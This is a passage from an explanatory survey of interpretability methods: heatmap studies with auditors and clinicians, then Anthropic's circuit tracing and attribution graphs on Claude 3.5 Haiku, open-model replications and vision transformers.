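| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
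| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to a fair degree when the network didn't use it. On dog photographs, the gradient scored higher for the network that didn't use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71). The tag's sharp edges may partly explain this. An auditor could easily raise a false alarm about a tag the network doesn't use.

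For the blurred background, the scores on hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps barely pointed to the cue at all. (The paper's appendix also lists what seem to be scores of the same kind for blur that are far higher, from 0.49 to 0.92, so this result is less secure than the one for the tag.)

Someone who doesn't know about the tag might only look at images without it. On these images, the gradient maps of faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37. A user with a single network would still have difficulty using the maps to detect the fault, because they have no sound copy to compare it with, and the maps of two sound networks can also differ a lot.

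Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. They tested SmoothGrad heatmaps, lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

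| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they were given both concept scores and a warning. Concept scores work only if someone has already thought of the cue and collected examples of it. Even without a warning, though, people shown heatmaps gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, which might make a careful user look further.

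*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues after all. However, it proposes a score for comparing explanation methods, and a person might not notice a difference that the score detects.

Colin and colleagues' participants worked out a cue that nobody had told them about, but they had been asked to look for the model's rule and saw many photographs in which the background decided the answer. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise that an auditor who wants to confirm that a network relies on a visible cue needs images that contain the cue and heatmaps for the class it indicates. An auditor who picks other images or another class could miss the fault.

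### Doctors reading with and without heatmaps

BagNet's exact heatmaps should help people judge a model better than approximate ones do. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used a BagNet with 33-pixel patches to detect early diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina. Trained with a penalty that pushes most of the heatmap towards zero, the model classified 90.6 percent of test photographs correctly, compared with 91.4 percent for a ResNet-50. Of the boxes drawn around the patches with the most evidence, 94 percent contained damage that eye doctors had marked, compared with 66 percent of boxes based on Guided Backprop and the ResNet-50.

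Six eye doctors, three of whom had co-written the paper, then judged whether photographs showed the disease. They did this under three conditions: without help, with the model's prediction and confidence, and with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes. Each set of 60 photographs was split equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right for exactly 75 percent.

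| | Alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the model's prediction. With it, the doctors did about as well as the model alone, so they may have improved mainly by following its answers. The boxes added less than three percentage points, or about ten correct answers in 360. Djoumessi and colleagues stress that for mild disease, only the version with boxes was significantly better than no help. But the difference between that version and the prediction alone was not significant there either (p = 0.13). The difference may be real, but a larger study would be needed to establish that.

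The boxes had a much clearer effect on speed, cutting the time per photograph by about a quarter. Practice could explain some of this if the doctors did the three tasks in the order listed, although they were no faster on the second than on the first. A box around a tiny lesion saves a doctor from searching the whole retina, and the doctor can then see what is inside the box. Early retinopathy is close to an ideal case for BagNet because it causes small, separate spots of damage. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be worse for advanced disease, where the damage covers large areas.

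Including a BagNet in a model does not guarantee useful heatmaps. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) combined the features of a BagNet-33 with those of a ResNet-50 to detect a muscle disease in MRI scans. This improved the predictions, but the output was no longer an exact sum over patches, as it is in a BagNet. Assessments by seven radiologists showed that the heatmaps still had problems with anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

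Other studies with approximate heatmaps also found that the prediction matters more than the explanation. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one of these studies as having a low risk of bias. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. When the heatmaps led them to change their decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time.

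An earlier study of diabetic retinopathy was more favourable. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, eye doctors graded more accurately with both predictions and Integrated Gradients heatmaps than with predictions only or no assistance. But assistance made them less accurate for patients without the disease, the opposite of what Djoumessi and colleagues found.

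A recent study of lung scans found a larger gain, but it is hard to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they read about 25 percent faster. They had already read the same scans without the heatmaps, so they may have remembered some scans. The husky experiment has the same weakness.

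### When the model is wrong

People tend to follow a model's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. The readers saw no explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a heatmap would have alerted them to the errors.

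In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 457 hospital clinicians judge a model. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. They saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that were deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays as explanations. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time, and the table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw predictions.

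| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study provides no good evidence of a useful effect but doesn't rule one out.

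The heatmaps of the biased models did highlight irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients, but the clinicians still did not correct for the bias. Seeing snow behind a wolf is enough to recognise the problem, but a clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that bone density reveals age and that the model is using age as a shortcut. Jabbour similarly says that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means.

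Djoumessi and colleagues found no harm from wrong predictions, with or without boxes. But the model was wrong for only 15 of the 60 photographs in each set, which gives 90 answers for each kind of help, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The boxes on wrong predictions could also look convincing. Two clinicians examined 30 healthy photographs that the model had confidently classified as diseased, and the highlighted patches typically contained real abnormalities that were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

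*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark, suggests that this is common in chest X-rays too. It compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. When a network named the wrong condition, its map still put more attribution on real abnormalities than expected by chance. One network's maps also highlighted the abnormality in 51.4 percent of the cases where the network missed the condition. Hospital staff who check a model before use might take such a map as a sign that the diagnosis is right. The map may even be faithful, since a network can use the right region and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The study did not test readers, so it does not show how often such maps mislead people.

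By contrast, Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, found that LIME mostly highlighted regions outside the lungs when their three networks misclassified lung scans. A reviewer could use this pattern as a warning, but the reported accuracies imply only about a dozen errors across the three networks, too few to rely on.

An explanation can help people find one kind of error but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about models that classify how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but it did not help them evaluate the model's logic for assigning a stage.

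### More trust, with mixed results

Doctors often say they like heatmaps. In one study covered by the 2026 review of medical imaging, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reports that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven imaging studies. Such ratings are weak evidence that explanations help, because the neurosurgeons' accuracy hardly improved and Jabbour's clinicians followed biased models despite the heatmaps.

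Results are more mixed in studies that measure performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of many kinds of medical AI, found 13 studies of whether explanations change clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Explanations also lowered trust in some studies, including two in which they accompanied incorrect advice, where lower trust is desirable.

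## Local replacement models of language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Masking words could show that the answer depends on "Dallas" and "capital", and a method such as SPEX could measure their joint effect. Neither would show whether the model first infers that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To distinguish these possibilities, an explanation must use features inside the network.

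*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looks for such steps by building a more readable stand-in for the model and studying how its parts affect one another. For a single prompt, the method can make the stand-in's output match the model's exactly, but the way it does this makes the match much weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems.

### From neurons to features

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each token separately. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons inconvenient parts for an explanation. A common hypothesis, known as superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features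 overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this idea.

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. Researchers train it to produce nearly the same output from the same input, using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active for any token. These units are also called features, although they are parts of the transcoder rather than the text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly, such as passages that mention Texas.

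In an ordinary transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to every later layer. If $x^\ell$ is the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

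JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ to reduce the sum of a penalty on active features and the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP's output.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the figures are 10 million features, 88 active per token and an error of 11.5 percent.

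Cross-layer features make explanations shorter. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner, ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven consecutive features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may be less faithful to the original model. In the ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter explanation omits this reinforcement.

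### The stand-in without corrections

The most direct test is to replace every MLP with the transcoder's approximation of it, leave attention unchanged, and run the resulting model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on about 50 percent of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on easier text. Agreement of 50 percent is also far above chance, since there are thousands of possible tokens. Still, a replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is not a safe guide to how the original model reached its answer.

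Part of the problem is that small errors accumulate. The replacement model is trained on inputs from the original model, but when it runs, each layer receives the slightly wrong output of earlier layers, so it has to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### Making the match exact

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it and build a local replacement model from the results. They make three changes:

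- They record the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier token, and keep them fixed.
- They fix the denominators that the model uses to normalise its lists of numbers, because these also depend on the input.
- For every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's imitation.

The local replacement model now reproduces the original model's outputs on this prompt exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. If every feature were always zero, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact even though the features explained nothing.

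An imitation can match a network's output exactly on one input and still compute the wrong function. Suppose part of a network computes $x_1 x_2$ and the imitation computes $x_1 + x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the correct output is 6 and the imitation gives 5, so adding an error term of 1 makes the imitation exact. But if $x_1$ changes to 0 and the error term stays fixed, the network's output falls to 0, while the corrected imitation gives 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

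Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. The important test is whether the replacement model still agrees with the original model when something inside them changes, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

### The attribution graph

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Between two features there is now only adding, copying by fixed proportions and multiplying by fixed weights. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and each unit of it adds $w_{s \to t}$ to the input of a later feature $t$, then the link between them has the strength

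$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming links. These links form the attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. An error term has outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the graph does not explain its origin.

Each feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so the graph is additive at each step but not as a whole. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 from a Texas feature and 4 from a feature for capitals. The total of 7 activates it, but neither input is enough alone. The graph can represent a calculation that needs both inputs, which a single weighted sum of words cannot. However, someone who sees the links of 3 and 4 but doesn't know the threshold cannot tell that both are necessary.

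Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes. They take the absolute value of each link and scale the links into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled links, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, usually about a tenth of the total. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, many with similar roles. When a model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, although only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

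Researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a simple diagram of the links between them. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The published diagram therefore shows only selected parts of a pruned graph, and that graph describes an approximation of the original model.

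### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

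These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. They suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas supernode weakened the Texas supernode but hardly affected the features that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

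In the best test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the Dallas prompt, suppressed its Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, we would not expect California features to make it answer with the capital of California. The experiment does not show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also worked in some cases but took stronger activation, which suggests that those features fit less well into the same mechanism.

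Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the result. But they present the example as a success and say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The example shows that Haiku can combine two facts internally, but not that it usually does.

### How far the tests go

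Some effects in such experiments are bound to appear, because the graph's links are computed from the same fixed weights that carry an intervention forward. If the graph has a direct link from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B. Effects further downstream are more informative, especially those on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also had to choose which layers to intervene in, and typically used the choice with the largest effect. They often had to push features well beyond zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

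For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiment supports the existence of two separate paths more strongly than any exact account of how they work.

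In broader tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

The local replacement model did less well at predicting the full effect of a change. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers the changes diverged much more, especially in size. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so reproducing normal outputs more accurately evidently does not guarantee that the replacement model responds to changes as the original does.

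### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error terms.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it counts only paths that avoid error terms at every step. In a chain from a token through two features to the output, suppose each of the three links supplies 80 percent of the next node's input and an error term supplies the rest. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51.

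For one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. They explained nearly as much of each step, but their paths were longer, so errors could enter at more points.

Pruning lowers the scores further. In the graph for another invented acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting kept, and 0.58 with 27 nodes, which a person could read fairly quickly.

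These scores describe the local replacement model, not the original. A transcoder with no error on its training data would score a perfect 1 on prompts from that data, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it might still have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ on unusual inputs. A low score is a clear sign that much is unexplained, but a high score still has to be confirmed with an intervention.

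### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns keeps the graph simple, but the graph then cannot explain how those patterns arose. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows links from the earlier "Sally" to this answer. The model presumably attended to the earlier "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this step, which is the interesting part of the computation.

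The graph also fails to explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. It shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature active at option B, but not how the attention patterns helped the model identify 1945 as correct. On further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers and that affect the choice, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

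Error terms can be just as damaging. When someone asked Haiku for malware in garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. This makes the method less useful for investigating unusual behaviour.

The graph also includes only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about an unfamiliar person, researchers would need to know why the features that promote declining were inactive. They can add inactive features to the graph, but only if they already suspect that those features matter.

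The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a feature that seems to be for saying "during" is really for something narrower. They could check addition features on all 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, and found that many of the labels they had given from ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labeled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels on vaguer subjects, such as kinds of refusal, to be worse.

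Standard scores may not catch this. Shi and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reconstructs a layer's values instead of imitating its computation. In that work, autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting directions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on Claude because its weights are private. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) announced software that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights, and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring the graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes the software and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

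Training the transcoders takes the most computation. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provided public code for this in *CLT-Forge* and used it on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on eight graphics processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, higher than in Anthropic's "telephone" example. The models and prompts differ, so this does not show that their transcoders are better. Their graphs also keep attention fixed, which they list first among the limitations.

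Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, but grouped the features by fixed rules instead of by hand. They record where each feature becomes active on a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Features with the same role and associated word form one supernode.

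Their rules grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public graph that people annotated for the same prompt grouped 21 features into five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. By the replacement score, the stricter measure, the readable human-annotated graph leaves out more than two thirds of the influence on the output.

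Birardi and Paulo then tested their groups on a much larger scale than the original swap of Texas for California. For every pair of US states, they suppressed the features of one and amplified those of the other, and checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. They did the same for books and their authors, companies and their founders, and painters and their first names. For comparison, they used random features from the same layers and the features with the most influence in the graph. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

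| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the named concept, and the original success with capitals extends beyond one prompt and one model. The attention patterns were also free to change here, which makes the test harder to pass. But the success rates are inflated, because Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of features for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. They ran a similar search for strength on the controls, so comparing the results with the controls is fairer than taking the percentages alone.

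Some combinations also included features for the answer. If amplifying features for "Austin" leads the model to output "Austin", the label is probably right, but this is not evidence that the model normally uses Texas as an intermediate step. For painters, more than four in five swaps failed.

### Vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders for CLIP, a vision transformer that learned from captioned images. CLIP processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token, the classification token, gathers information from the patches and provides the final representation of the image.

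They replaced the MLPs in more and more of the network's 12 layers, without error terms, and measured how often the network still classified images correctly. The table shows results for 100 ImageNet classes, on which the original network's accuracy was 80.4 percent.

| MLPs replaced | For the classification token only | For all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five layers | 80.7% | 80.4% |
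| Last nine layers | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All twelve layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing the MLPs for the classification token alone does not reduce accuracy, but this is an easy test because the original MLPs still process all 49 patches into which this version of CLIP divides a photograph. When the transcoder has to handle the patches too, accuracy falls by more than 11 points, although on average it reproduces about 90 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs. As in the language models, small errors in the early layers build up. Ordinary transcoders were slightly more accurate in this hardest case, at 70.1 percent, so the cross-layer design did not help accuracy here.

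Chatzoudis and colleagues also split the output of each imitated MLP into contributions from the layers whose features produced it. For the patches, most of the output came from features in the same layer, while for the classification token it came from many layers. Removing the highest-ranked contribution to the last MLP lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, but accuracy on COCO, another set of photographs, fell only from 43.3 to 43.0 percent.

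These contributions show which layers matter, but they do not explain how CLIP gets from a beak and feathers to the label "flamingo". They also leave out attention, the only way the patches exchange information. The transcoders therefore cannot explain how a vision transformer uses the arrangement of parts in the visual anagrams.

### The aim of a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by dividing the model into readable components and describing how they interact. Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier by Google DeepMind's team, described a similar move away from ambitious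 reverse-engineering.

Lindsey attributes the shift to the needs of current safety work. There are more real cases of unwanted behaviour to investigate, and newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer faults. An investigator may only need to know whether a particular concept was active when a model did something wrong, and a partial explanation is sometimes enough for that.
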